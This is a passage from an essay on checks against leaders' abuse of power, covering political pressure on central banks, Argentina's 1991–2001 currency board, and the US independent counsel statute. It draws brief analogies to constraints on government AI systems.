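Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7 percent over the following decade, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra inflation a year. The model assumes that prices rise at first, so it estimates only how far they rise and for how long, though two simpler methods also showed a strong rise.

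The pressure brought no clear gain in output or employment. In Barro and Gordon's inflation model, a government can create a boom only by surprising people, and presidential pressure on the Fed often isn't a surprise because newspapers report it. Drechsel found that this pressure raised expected inflation much more than an ordinary interest-rate cut did. A president who publicly pressures the central bank may therefore raise inflation without creating a boom.

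Historians disagree about how much Burns gave in. Robert Hetzel argued that Burns blamed inflation on causes such as the power of unions, in which case he might have kept money easy anyway. His colleagues' votes suggest that they thought he went too far, though they did not outvote him. Of the 22 dissenting votes on the Fed's rate-setting committee before the 1972 election, 20 favored tighter policy, while 12 of the 17 after it favored easier policy.

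### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump has used more visible methods. He spent much of 2025 demanding that the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, cut interest rates. That August he announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before she joined the board. Cook denied the allegations and sued. The law allows a president to dismiss Fed governors only "for cause", and the courts kept her in office while the case went on.

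On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that Cook could stay on the Fed's board for the rest of the litigation. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the administration's position would turn her protection into "little more than at-will employment", according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court stops Trump firing of Fed board member* (2026). Trump had to give Cook notice of the allegations and a chance to respond, and his social media posts were not enough. A court could then review his decision. On the same day, the justices let presidents dismiss the members of most other independent agencies at will. Roberts justified the exception for the Fed by its long tradition of independence.

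The protection is narrow. Four justices dissented, so a single vote decided the case, though only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the protection was unconstitutional. The majority did not settle whether the mortgage allegations, if true, would be sufficient cause.

The ruling also left Trump a way to try again. Over the summer the White House notified Cook that Trump was considering trying again to remove her, as Law360's *Trump Renews Bid To Oust Fed's Cook Over Mortgage Claims* reported. It then set up a "committee of inquiry" of Trump's top economic adviser, his choice for labor secretary, and another agency head he had appointed. The committee is supposed to give Cook the notice and chance to respond that the court required, then recommend whether there is cause to fire her. Cook refused in November to take part, and her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made,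 according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration has scheduled the hearing for December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that both sides have asked the judge to pause her lawsuit.

As part of the campaign against Powell, the Justice Department investigated his testimony to Congress about the costly renovation of the Fed's headquarters. The investigation became public in January 2026, and Powell called it a pretext for pressure over interest rates. In March a federal judge threw out the two subpoenas to the Fed, finding that prosecutors had issued them for an improper purpose and had produced almost no evidence of a crime, according to *美司法部长* (2026), by the Chinese financial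 news service 财联社. Meanwhile, Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, promised to oppose any nominee to the Fed until the matter was resolved. The department closed the investigation in April. Tillis's threat may have mattered as much as the judge's ruling, because Trump wanted the Senate to confirm a new chair.

Powell's term as chair ended in May, but he took the unusual step of staying on as a governor, which denied Trump a vacancy to fill. He can hold that post until January 2028. The Fed's inspector general reported in September that Powell had committed no crime, though the Fed had managed the renovation badly. Trump again called on him to resign, but the attorney general said the Justice Department would not reopen the case (Brown, 2026, *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell*).

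Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice for Fed chair, had called for lower rates while seeking the job, and Trump said he would not have picked him without confidence that rates would come down. Inflation was above 4 percent by the time Warsh took over in late May, and in September the Fed raised rates for the first time in more than three years. Reuters' *Warsh says politics played no role in Fed's rate decision* (2026) attributes Warsh's hard line to persistent inflation and to investors' doubts about his independence. A chair whom investors suspect of serving the president may have to be tougher on inflation than one they trust, because they would see a rate cut from him as obedience to the president.

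Trump blamed the rate increase on Warsh's "hostile" and "partisan" colleagues, including Cook, and did not attack Warsh himself. In October, Cook voted for a further increase, while Warsh and nine others voted to wait. The Fed has resisted Trump so far, but he could still change its policy by replacing the people he blames.

### How often governments press central banks

These cases are dramatic, but political pressure on central banks is fairly common. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, used analysts' reports on 118 central banks and found that about 10 percent faced reported pressure in an average year between 2010 and 2018. In an earlier version of the study, 39 percent had faced it at least once since 2010, and the government wanted easier money in more than nine out of ten cases.

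Binder found that governments pressured central banks with strong legal independence about as often as others, except in poorer countries, where banks with more legal independence faced slightly less pressure. Reports of pressure were less common in democracies and in countries with more checks and balances. Inflation was higher where governments applied pressure. Pressure may raise inflation, but inflation may also lead to pressure, because high inflation leads to high interest rates, which politicians complain about. Analysts are also likely to miss political influence over a central bank that obeys so readily that the government doesn't need to pressure it.

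Populist leaders seem more inclined to interfere with central banks. Among 32 central banks in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024), pressure was about twice as common under populists as under other leaders. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, which draws on more than 9,000 analyst reports, found that populists were more likely to get the interest rates they wanted, often without changing the law. They were also more likely than other politicians to publicly pressure the bank "unless checked by financial markets".

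Brazil's central bank resisted pressure from a popular president. A 2021 law gave its governor a four-year term that overlapped two presidencies and required the Senate's consent to dismiss him. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to the presidency in January 2023 and spent months attacking the governor, Roberto Campos Neto, whom his rival Jair Bolsonaro had appointed. The bank kept its rate at 13.75 percent until August, by which time inflation had fallen sharply. Lula installed his own choice, Gabriel Galípolo, in January 2025. Galípolo, like Warsh, turned out to be less compliant than investors had feared. Inflation was rising again, and under him the bank raised its rate to 15 percent by June.

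### What slowed each method

A leader's attacks on a central bank's independence can be easy to mistake for ordinary politics. The table begins with the methods that are hardest to recognize.

| Method | Example | What slowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Private pressure | Nixon's letters and calls to Burns | Very little |
| Public criticism | Lula's attacks on Campos Neto | The governor's fixed term |
| Appointments | Trump's choice of Warsh | Inflation, investors' doubts and the votes of other Fed officials |
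| Investigations | The inquiry into Powell | A judge, and a senator from Trump's party |
| Dismissals | Three Turkish governors, and the attempt against Cook | Courts in the United States, but nothing in time in Turkey |
| Change of mandate | None of these leaders tried it | Not tested |

None of these presidents needed to change the central bank's mandate. Legislators would have had to debate a bill making inflation a lower priority for the bank, and investors could have read it. Erdoğan got lower interest rates without that debate by replacing governors.

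Courts protected Powell and Cook because both were willing to fight. Removal protection would not have helped Burns, who did not want to defy his friend. Such protection also slows a dismissal more reliably than it prevents one, as the White House committee on Cook illustrates. Delay can still be valuable. Cook has kept her vote for more than a year since Trump announced that he was firing her, and in October she used it to call for higher rates.

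Party colleagues can act sooner than a court, but only if the leader needs something from them. Tillis had a vote on a closely divided committee, and he had already announced he would not run again, so Trump could not threaten him with defeat in a primary. Turkish legislators had much less to withhold, because Erdoğan could appoint and dismiss central bank governors by decree.

Public opinion reacted more slowly than any of these. Turkish voters re-elected Erdoğan seven months after inflation reached 86 percent. His government had raised the minimum wage and let about two million people retire early, which is broadly consistent with the seesaw effect. Voters also had many other reasons to support or oppose him, while currency traders only had to judge whether the lira would fall.

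### Whether AI has anything like a bond market

Investors can punish an attack on a central bank within hours, and that speed makes the punishment a stronger deterrent. Suppose a leader gains 5 from a breach and loses 10 if punished. If investors are certain to punish the breach tomorrow, the leader ends up 5 worse off. If the only threat is an inquiry with an even chance of exposing the leader three years later, and the leader gives each year 0.8 times the weight of the one before, the expected loss is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 2.6, which is less than the gain from the breach.

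Erdoğan's experience shows that even a fast market reaction can fail to restrain a leader. The lira's fall after he dismissed Ağbal hurt Turks with foreign debts and anyone who bought imported goods, but he could tolerate their losses for two more years. Investors can also underreact to a threat. Markets barely moved when Trump announced Cook's dismissal, perhaps because investors expected the courts to reinstate her. If so, the muted reaction reflected confidence in the courts and would not have protected central bank independence if they had ruled the other way.

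State AI has no close counterpart to these markets, because nobody trades an asset whose price depends mainly on whether a military planning system would still refuse an unlawful order. Ordinary bond prices would respond to some abuses. If a president used the tax office's AI to ruin companies owned by opponents, investors would fear for their own property and might sell the country's debt. They would have much less reason to sell if the president used AI to track protesters, because protesters own little that investors care about.

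An AI company could punish a breach almost as fast as a trader could, by cutting off the system it supplies. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security is meant to prevent such cutoffs, at least for systems on which US forces depend. Allied governments could stop sharing intelligence, and engineers could resign, but they would first have to find out about the breach.

A government could try to create a financial penalty. Chile has sold bonds that pay more interest if the country misses its climate targets. A government could sell bonds whose interest rate rises unless outside inspectors certify every month that its AI still refuses unlawful orders. The price of these bonds would give the public an early warning if investors began to doubt the inspectors or the system. But an extra percentage point on $10 billion of debt is only $100 million a year, which would not deter a leader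 who expected the breach to keep them in power.

Twelve people vote on the Fed's interest rates, and they leave at different times, so even a determined president needs years to replace most of them. An AI system also lacks this protection, because a single update could change every copy overnight.

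## Currency boards and dollarization, and Argentina's collapse in 2001

A currency board issues local money only in exchange for a foreign currency, at a fixed rate. Nobody on it sets interest rates or decides how much money to create, so under this system Erdoğan would have had no central bank governor to replace. Argentina adopted a close copy of it in 1991 and kept it for almost eleven years.

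### How a currency board works

Hong Kong runs the best-known currency board. *A Modern Day Currency Board System*, published by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, describes a model system in which the basic money supply can change only when foreign reserves change by a matching amount. For example, if one peso is worth one dollar, a country with 100 million pesos in circulation can add another million only when its reserves grow by $1 million.

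| | What it holds | What it has issued |
|---|---|---|
| Currency board | $100 million in foreign reserves | 100 million pesos |
| Ordinary central bank | $40 million in foreign reserves and 60 million pesos in government bonds | 100 million pesos |

If the government wants an extra 10 million pesos to pay its soldiers, an ordinary central bank can print them and take a government bond in return. A currency board would first need another $10 million in reserves, so the government has to raise taxes, borrow or cut other spending. If people lose faith in the peso and try to exchange 50 million pesos for dollars, a central bank with $40 million in reserves runs out. A currency board can pay everyone and still have a dollar for each remaining peso.

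The guarantee covers the notes but not money in bank accounts. If the country's commercial banks hold 20 million pesos in cash against 200 million in deposits, they cannot pay all their depositors at once. A central bank could print money and lend it to them, but according to the SAGE Encyclopedia of Business Ethics and Society, a currency board cannot rescue banks or lend to the government.

Under full dollarization, a country withdraws its own notes and uses a foreign currency, usually the US dollar. It gives up the interest that a currency board earns on its reserves. A board that holds $100 million in US bonds at 4 percent earns $4 million a year, while dollar notes earn nothing. Dollarization is also harder to reverse than a currency board. A government with a board can devalue over a weekend by announcing a new exchange rate, because people already hold its notes and have contracts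 in its currency. A dollarized government cannot devalue the dollars people hold. It would have to print a new currency and make people accept it for wages and savings, and anyone who saw this coming would withdraw their savings from the bank first.

### Argentina ties its hands

Consumer prices in Argentina rose by more than 3,000 percent in 1989. President Raúl Alfonsín left office five months early, and his successor, Carlos Menem, failed several times to bring inflation under control. In February 1991 prices were still rising by 27 percent a month, fast enough to double every three months.

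On March 27, 1991, Congress passed the Convertibility Law, which Menem's economy minister, Domingo Cavallo, had designed. The law guaranteed that 10,000 australes could be exchanged for a dollar, and from 1992 a new peso was worth one dollar. The central bank had to back the money it issued with reserves, though it could count some of the government's dollar bonds as reserves, which a strict currency board could not. The law also banned contracts that raised prices automatically with inflation.

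Menem governed under this limit for more than eight years, so he bound himself as well as his successors. He gained from it quickly. Monthly inflation fell to 2.8 percent by May, according to *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004), by the International Monetary Fund's Independent Evaluation Office. The office's yearly figures show both the recovery and the collapse.

| Year | Economic growth | Inflation | Foreign reserves at year-end |
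|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 10.5% | 84.0% | $6.2 billion |
| 1993 | 6.3% | 7.4% | $14.0 billion |
| 1995 | −2.8% | 1.6% | $14.5 billion |
| 1997 | 8.1% | 0.3% | $22.3 billion |
| 1999 | −3.4% | −1.8% | $26.3 billion |
| 2001 | −4.4% | −1.5% | $14.6 billion |
| 2002 | −10.9% | 41.0% | $10.5 billion |

Currency boards became fashionable. In 1992 the US Congress let the IMF use a $12 billion increase in the American contribution to support them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Currency Board as an Alternative to a Central Bank*.

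The first serious test came after Mexico devalued its currency in December 1994 and investors pulled their money out of Argentina as well. Menem faced an election in May 1995 and would have been tempted to print money if he had been free to. Instead, his government raised the sales tax from 18 to 21 percent and cut public employees' wages. The economy shrank that year, but Menem won and growth soon returned. The IMF, which had doubted the plan in 1991, came to support it publicly, and in October 1998 its managing director appeared with Menem and called Argentina's recent experience "exemplary".

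### From recession to collapse

By then a recession had begun. Russia's default in August 1998 had frightened investors away from developing countries, and the prices of Argentina's exports were falling. The dollar was rising, and the peso rose with it. In January 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, let its currency fall sharply, which made Argentine goods expensive there. Most countries in this position would let their currency fall, but Argentina could adjust only through lower wages and prices. These came down slowly, and in the meantime businesses closed and workers lost their jobs.

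Menem's government responded by announcing that it might tighten the limit by adopting the dollar outright. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the announcement alone reassured investors, but the government did not adopt the dollar. The peg was so popular that both main candidates in the 1999 presidential election promised to keep it, and the winner, Fernando de la Rúa, could hardly abandon it.

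In March 2001 de la Rúa brought Cavallo back as economy minister. Over the next few months, the government announced plans to eventually tie the peso to the euro as well as the dollar, and passed a law requiring a balanced budget, with automatic spending cuts if revenue fell short. Investors saw many of these measures as desperate or impractical. Meanwhile, the Convertibility Law stopped the central bank from printing money to cover deficits, but several provinces that had run out of pesos got around this by paying their employees in small bonds, which shops accepted as money.

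At the end of August 2001, Congress passed a law declaring bank deposits "intangible", or untouchable. The law barred the state from delaying their repayment, changing their currency or swapping them for government bonds, and gave depositors' claims the status of constitutionally protected property. But governments seldom make such promises unless people already suspect that the state might seize their savings, and depositors kept withdrawing their money. The total held in cash and bank accounts fell by about a fifth that year.

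On December 1 the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. A few days later the IMF withheld its next loan payment because Argentina had missed its budget targets. Riots and looting spread, more than thirty people died, and de la Rúa resigned on December 20. An interim president announced that the country would stop paying its foreign debt. In early January 2002 Congress passed an emergency law that ended the one-to-one peg and suspended the guarantee on deposits, which Congress had passed a little over four months earlier.

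The government then converted dollar deposits into pesos at 1.40 pesos to the dollar, with a later adjustment for inflation. By the end of 2002 a dollar cost 3.40 pesos, so before that adjustment, savings of $1,000 had become 1,400 pesos, worth about $410. The economy shrank by 11 percent that year and by nearly 20 percent in total from 1998. Unemployment rose above 20 percent.

### Four explanations

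Michael Mussa, a former chief economist of the IMF, blamed government borrowing for the collapse. Argentina missed its deficit targets every year from 1994, even when the economy grew faster than expected. This was partly because Menem wanted a third term, which the constitution forbade, and he and his rivals in the Peronist party used public spending to compete for the nomination. Public debt rose from 38 percent of national income in 1997 to 62 percent in 2001.

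Those figures were not unusually high. Bulgaria's public debt averaged 74 percent of national income between 1998 and 2003, and its currency board survived. But nearly all of Argentina's debt was in foreign currencies, and the country exported little. Its foreign debt, public and private, averaged more than four times its annual exports, compared with one and a half times in Bulgaria.

Other economists, such as Javier González Fraga, a former head of Argentina's central bank, blamed the peg itself. The United States accounted for only about 15 percent of Argentina's trade, and the two economies did not rise and fall together, so a strong dollar could hurt Argentina when its economy was already weak. It was hard to tell how overvalued the peso was. In the spring of 2000, Goldman Sachs put the overvaluation at 7 percent, JP Morgan at 13 and Deutsche Bank at 17.

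Guillermo Calvo and colleagues emphasized the sudden loss of foreign capital after Russia's default. That loss explains the timing of the collapse better than its scale, since other countries faced it too. Brazil, for example, gave up its peg in 1999, and its economy still grew slightly that year.

The fourth explanation is that nobody had planned a way out. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office thinks 1996 and 1997 may have been the last chance to leave the peg with little damage, because peso and dollar interest rates were close and foreign money was plentiful. But the peg was working then, and few people saw a reason to leave it. By August 1999, IMF staff privately expected that leaving would be "extremely difficult, if not chaotic". They did not raise the subject with the Argentine government, partly because a leak could have started a run on the peso.

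The office mainly blames the combination of weak budgets and a peg that required strong ones. It is part of the IMF, which lent Argentina billions to maintain the peg, but it also criticizes the IMF for lending too long. Debt, the dollar's rise and the loss of foreign capital explain why Argentina was under such strain, but none of them alone explains why the end was so violent. The lack of a way out of the peg seems to be the most important reason for that.

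### Why a harder limit breaks harder

Argentina's leaders made the peg hard to leave because in 1991 nobody would have trusted one that was easy to abandon. Companies, families and the government then made leaving even harder by borrowing in dollars, expecting a dollar to always cost one peso. For a family earning 1,000 pesos a month, a $20,000 debt equaled 20 months' income before the devaluation, but would have equaled 68 months' income at 3.40 pesos to the dollar. In 2002 the government converted many such bank loans to pesos at one peso per dollar, which rescued the borrowers but left banks and taxpayers with much of the loss.

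A small model shows the trade-off. Suppose that keeping a peg causes a country no loss in 80 percent of years, a loss of 20 units in the 15 percent with a mild recession, and a loss of 60 in the 5 percent with a severe one. A government leaves the peg if staying would cause a larger loss than leaving.

| Cost of leaving | Years in which the peg breaks | Loss when it breaks | Average loss per year |
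|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| 50 | 5% | 50 | 5.5 |

The harder peg breaks a quarter as often but does five times as much damage when it breaks. Its average loss includes the mild recessions the country now has to endure. It is still the better choice if the extra trust it creates, through lower inflation and cheaper loans, is worth more than 3.5 a year. It will also look safer than it is after many good years. In Argentina, leaving the peg became more damaging over time, so surviving the 1995 crisis made people more confident in the peg and made its eventual failure worse.

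A leader who gains trust by accepting a limit may leave office before it does harm. Menem enjoyed most of the good years and left in December 1999, two years before the collapse. De la Rúa inherited a currency peg that he could not relax, and his presidency did not survive it. Abandoning the peg earlier would probably have done less damage to the country, but it would have broken his main economic promise, and holding on gave him at least some chance of being rescued by a better world economy.

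### Hong Kong, Bulgaria and Ecuador

Other hard limits on money have lasted. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office compared Argentina with several economies that had currency boards or used the dollar. The comparison uses averages over different periods, all ending by 2003.

| | Argentina | Hong Kong | Bulgaria | Ecuador |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign trade, as a share of the economy | 16% | 239% | 84% | 53% |
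| Share of trade with the economy whose currency it relied on | 15% | 15% | 51% | 33% |
| Government budget balance, as a share of the economy | −2.5% | 0.2% | −0.4% | 0.8% |
| Foreign reserves, as a share of the money the central bank had issued | 120% | 472% | 196% | 137% |

Hong Kong has pegged its currency to the US dollar since 1983, though it does no larger a share of its trade with the United States than Argentina did. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, Hong Kong's economy shrank by about 6 percent, and consumer prices then fell for more than five years. The peg survived, helped by the government's huge reserves and low debt, and by wages and rents that could fall. The government also never had to face a general election, and that freedom may be one reason closed regimes favor pegs.

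Bulgaria adopted its currency board in 1997, after a banking crisis and hyperinflation, and left it for a stricter commitment, the euro. It joined on January 1, 2026, at 1.95583 lev per euro, the rate the board had long maintained (Croatian National Bank, *Bulgaria introduces the euro*, 2026). About 70 percent of government debt was already in euros, according to the European Central Bank. A devaluation would have made that debt much harder to repay, but joining the euro left it unchanged. Bulgaria also gained a seat on the council that sets euro interest rates, after more than 25 years of following decisions in which it had no vote. Some Bulgarians still opposed the change (Oelofse, *Bulgaria joins eurozone despite opposition*, 2026). Few countries can leave a currency board this way, because it requires a currency union willing to admit them.

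In January 2000, during a banking collapse, Ecuador's president, Jamil Mahuad, announced that the country would adopt the dollar. He fell from power less than two weeks later, but his successors kept the policy. Rafael Correa, an economist who had criticized dollarization, governed from 2007 to 2017 and left it in place because ordinary Ecuadorians wanted to keep their dollars. But dollarization did not make the government pay its debts. Correa defaulted on foreign bonds in 2008 because he considered the debt illegitimate, although the country could afford the payments. A limit on printing money can last for decades without restraining leaders in other ways.

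### Milei's promise

Javier Milei won Argentina's presidency in 2023 after promising to adopt the dollar and close the central bank. Martinez explains in *Tras el anuncio de cambios en el Banco Central, qué piensa Milei* (2026) that Milei, as a libertarian, sees no proper role for one. Three years after his election, Argentina still has the peso and its central bank.

Milei has settled for restricting the central bank instead of closing it as he promised. On November 26, 2026, Congress passed a reform of the bank's charter that makes preserving the value of the currency its only goal. The bank may no longer give the Treasury short-term advances or buy bonds directly from it, according to M24Digital's *El Senado aprobó la reforma del Banco Central y vuelve a Diputados* (2026). Provisions like these accounted for lower inflation in Cukierman and colleagues' study of industrial countries. *Decisiones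 fuertes para volver a la función básica del Banco Central* (Ferreres, 2026) described the government's plan in July as equivalent to closing the bank. That seems generous, since a later Congress can amend a charter much more easily than it could replace the dollar.

The reform also looks partly like a limit on Milei's successors. One of its aims is to protect the bank from future governments with different politics, according to La Arena's *Diputados convirtió en ley la reforma del Banco Central* (2026). Milei's original bill would have let a president dismiss the bank's leaders only with two-thirds of both chambers of Congress. The Senate reduced this to a simple majority of its own members, so a successor who controls the Senate could remove them. In the lower house, 141 members voted for the final version. Another 99, from the opposition, abstained rather than vote against it, because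 rejecting the Senate's changes might have let the government revive its original text.

Argentina may still be considering dollarization. In November the central bank told a team of its staff to study what dollarization would require, according to unnamed sources at the bank cited in Glezer's *El Banco Central empezó a trabajar en un plan de dolarización* (2026). The team reportedly began with the writings of Horacio Liendo, the lawyer who designed the 1991 law. Primera Fuente's *Banco Central* (2026) describes a gradual plan in which banks would lend more in dollars and companies would then use dollars to pay one another. Milei is preparing to run for re-election in 2027, so reviving his best-known promise may also be a campaign message.

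Since the 2001 crisis, Argentine banks have faced restrictions on lending dollars to companies that earn pesos, because a devaluation could ruin those companies. In August 2026 the central bank loosened the restrictions, an early step that repeats part of what happened in the 1990s. If many of these companies borrow dollars, a devaluation would do more damage, which would make a future promise not to devalue easier to believe.

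### AI with rules that nobody can change

A government could make a similar commitment with AI. Suppose it builds a military planning system that refuses certain orders, including any operation in the capital that a particular court has not approved. To convince the public, the government seals the rules in the hardware and destroys the only means of changing them. No president could then quietly remove a rule, and a legislature that trusts the system might let it take over much of the army's planning.

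The army would come to depend on the system, as Argentine borrowers came to depend on the peg. It might dismiss most of its human planners, which would make the system very hard to abandon. If an invader then captured the court and the system refused to plan the capital's defense, nobody could correct the one rule behind the refusal. The government would have to choose between losing the city and switching the whole system off.

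The country would need a replacement immediately, and the quickest one to install might be a system that obeys the president. The country would then have weaker protection than if the legislature had been able to amend the original rules. It would also have few human planners left who could refuse an unlawful order. A limit that is hard to change may hold completely until it breaks, and then give no protection. Argentina's economy began to recover within about a year, but a president who gained sole control of the army during such an emergency might never give it up.

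The AI system could also face something like a bank run. If commanders began to doubt that it would work in a war, each might quietly acquire an unrestricted one, just as depositors moved their savings into dollars. The official system would look as strict as before, but the army would rely on it less. Argentina's central bank published its reserves, so anyone could watch them fall in 2001. To detect a similar loss of confidence in the AI system, the public would need regular figures on how many lawful orders it had refused and how much work the army was doing without it.

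Planned exits can reduce the risk of a sudden break, though a leader may abuse them. Bulgaria's experience suggests that a government could also design and test a successor system while the old one still works, and keep the protections people have come to rely on.

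## The US independent counsel statute, 1978 to 1999

Lawmakers can give a limit a *sunset date*, on which it expires unless they renew it. The US independent counsel law needed renewal every five years. From 1978 to 1999, except for a gap of a year and a half, it let a panel of judges choose prosecutors to investigate the president and other senior officials. Jimmy Carter, Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton all signed versions of it, and an investigation under the last version led to Clinton's impeachment.

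### Watergate

Earlier presidents had sometimes let outsiders investigate their administrations. *The History of the Independent Counsel Provisions* (Harriger, 1998) describes how Calvin Coolidge handled the Teapot Dome scandal, in which oil companies had bribed a cabinet secretary. Republican senators warned him that a special counsel was likely, so he announced his own choices first, one from each party. Harry Truman's investigator of tax corruption, Newbold Morris, asked all government officials, including Truman, to fill in a questionnaire about their income and expenses. The attorney general fired Morris, and Truman then fired the attorney general.

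Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor, had slightly more protection when he investigated the Watergate scandal, which began with a break-in at the Democratic Party's headquarters in 1972. A Justice Department regulation allowed his removal only for "extraordinary improprieties". In October 1973 an appeals court ordered Richard Nixon to give Cox tape recordings of White House conversations. Nixon offered summaries instead, and Cox refused them. On October 20, Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Cox. Richardson refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third-ranking official, Robert Bork, carried out the order.

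*An Original Model of the Independent Counsel Statute* (Gormley, 1998) describes a "firestorm of public protest" that forced the appointment of a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. Nixon resigned the following August. Some people concluded that the system had worked, because even Nixon could not stop the investigation. Henry Ruth, a senior official in the Watergate prosecutor's office, was less confident, saying of the days before Jaworski's appointment that "it's impossible to describe how thin a thread existed". According to *The Independent Counsel Statute* (Priester, Rozelle and Horowitz, 1999), Congress eventually decided that political pressure and the attorney general's integrity were not enough to restore public trust.

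### How the law worked

Congress changed the statute's details at each renewal. The final version, described in Maskell's *Independent Counsel Provisions* (1998), automatically covered the president, the vice president, the cabinet, senior White House and Justice Department officials, the heads of the CIA and the IRS, and the leaders of the president's campaign committee.

If the attorney general received evidence that a cabinet secretary had taken a bribe, the attorney general had 30 days to decide whether the allegation was specific and came from a credible source. If so, or if the 30 days passed without a decision, the attorney general had to conduct a preliminary investigation of up to 90 days, which the judges could extend by 60 more days. The attorney general could not issue subpoenas, call a grand jury or offer immunity during the investigation, because Congress did not want the secretary's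 colleague to settle the case.

If the attorney general found reasonable grounds to investigate further, or reached no decision in time, he or she had to ask a panel of three federal judges to appoint an independent counsel. The chief justice chose these judges for two-year terms. The judges picked the counsel and used the attorney general's request to define the subject of the investigation. The counsel could also pursue related crimes, such as lying to investigators, but needed the attorney general's agreement to take on a new subject.

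An independent counsel had all the powers of a federal prosecutor, a permanent fund with no fixed limit, and no deadline. Only the attorney general could dismiss the counsel, and only for good cause or incapacity. The counsel could challenge a dismissal in court, and so had much stronger protection against removal than Cox did.

The attorney general, a presidential appointee, still decided whether to ask for a counsel. No court could review a refusal, and a request from Congress required only a written reply. Kenneth Starr, the best-known independent counsel, later complained that Congress had written the law for cases in which people could not trust the attorney general, and had then placed "total, unreviewable trust" in the attorney general (*Statement of Kenneth Starr* (1999)).

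### Why Carter and Reagan signed

Carter had campaigned on restoring integrity to government. In May 1977 he asked Congress to provide for special prosecutors, according to The Michigan Daily's *Carter seeks tough ethics code for executive branch* (1977). His support was probably sincere, but the law was also popular. The House approved the final bill by 370 to 23, and Carter signed it as part of the Ethics in Government Act in October 1978. A month earlier, he had congratulated the House in *Ethics in Government Legislation* (1978). He listed financial disclosure, an ethics office and limits on lobbying by former officials as campaign promises, but did not mention prosecutors.

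The first two prosecutors appointed under the law investigated claims that Carter's own chief of staff and campaign manager had used cocaine, and neither brought charges.

Reagan's motives for signing the first renewal, in January 1983, are harder to establish, but several of its terms suited the executive branch. Congress changed the title from "special prosecutor" to "independent counsel" to avoid reminding people of Watergate. It also told the attorney general to consider whether the Justice Department would normally prosecute the alleged offense, because the department would not have pursued the cocaine allegations against ordinary people. A new clause let the attorney general request counsels for people the law did not automatically cover.

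There is much more evidence about the 1987 renewal. By then an independent counsel was investigating the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan's officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the profits to support rebels in Nicaragua. In June the Justice Department said it would urge a veto, complaining that nothing was "too trivial for these people to investigate". The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the White House called some of the department's language intemperate and said Reagan had not decided. In October the *Statement of Administration Policy* (1987) warned that the department and the budget office would recommend a veto.

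The House then passed the bill 322–90 and the Senate 85–7, well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, as Stars and Stripes (1987) pointed out. Reagan signed it on December 15. In his *Statement on Signing the Independent Counsel Reauthorization Act of 1987*, he said he had "very strong doubts about its constitutionality" but did not want public confidence to suffer while the courts considered the question. His administration kept arguing in court that the law was invalid.

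A veto by Reagan would probably have failed and would have looked like an attempt to protect his aides. Scandal can therefore make a president accept a limit he thinks is wrong. But the public can then infer little about his motives from his acceptance, because almost any president in Reagan's position would have signed.

### *Morrison v. Olson*

Theodore Olson, a former Justice Department official, brought the challenge that Reagan hoped would succeed. An independent counsel, Alexia Morrison, was investigating whether he had testified falsely to Congress about environmental enforcement. On June 29, 1988, the Supreme Court upheld the law 7–1 in *Morrison v. Olson*. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the counsel was an "inferior" officer, whom the Constitution lets courts appoint. He also found that the law left the executive branch enough control, because the attorney general had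 to request each counsel and could dismiss one for good cause.

Justice Antonin Scalia dissented alone. He argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president and that prosecuting crimes is an executive power, so the president must be able to control every prosecutor. He also warned that an independent counsel begins with one person and has the time and money to keep looking until a crime turns up, while an ordinary prosecutor has many crimes to deal with and has to choose the most serious. If ordinary prosecutors behave unfairly, he said, voters can punish the president who appointed them, but they cannot punish anyone for the conduct of an independent counsel.

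Morrison closed her investigation in March 1989 without charging Olson. It had lasted almost three years and cost $2.1 million.

### Walsh and the lapse of 1992

Lawrence Walsh, a Republican and former judge, investigated Iran-Contra from December 1986 to August 1993. *Independent Counsels Appointed Under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978* (Maskell and Sullivan, 2006) lists seven guilty pleas and four trial convictions from his investigation. Other parts of the government undid much of his work.

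Congress wanted to tell the public what had happened, so it gave immunity to two central figures, Oliver North and John Poindexter, in return for their testimony. An appeals court later set their convictions aside because that testimony might have affected the trials. A judge dismissed the case against a CIA officer after the agency refused to release secrets he needed for his defense. On December 24, 1992, President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people, including the former defense secretary Caspar Weinberger, who was about to stand trial. Bush could not easily have removed Walsh, but the pardons ended the remaining cases anyway.

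The independent counsel law had lapsed nine days earlier. Republicans resented the investigations of their officials, especially Walsh's, and Congress passed no renewal in 1992. Bush therefore never had to veto a bill or explain himself to the public. Walsh could finish his work, but the judges could not appoint new independent counsels.

A sunset date makes this kind of ending much more likely. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an 80 percent chance of wanting to keep a law, and they decide independently. If the law needs renewal, the chance that all three agree to keep it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, so it has about a 49 percent chance of ending. If the law has no sunset date, it ends only when all three want to repeal it, which has a chance of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1 percent. (The example leaves out veto overrides, which make both renewal and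 repeal a little easier.) The Inspector General Act, which Carter signed two weeks before the ethics law, has no sunset date and is still in force.

### Clinton and Starr

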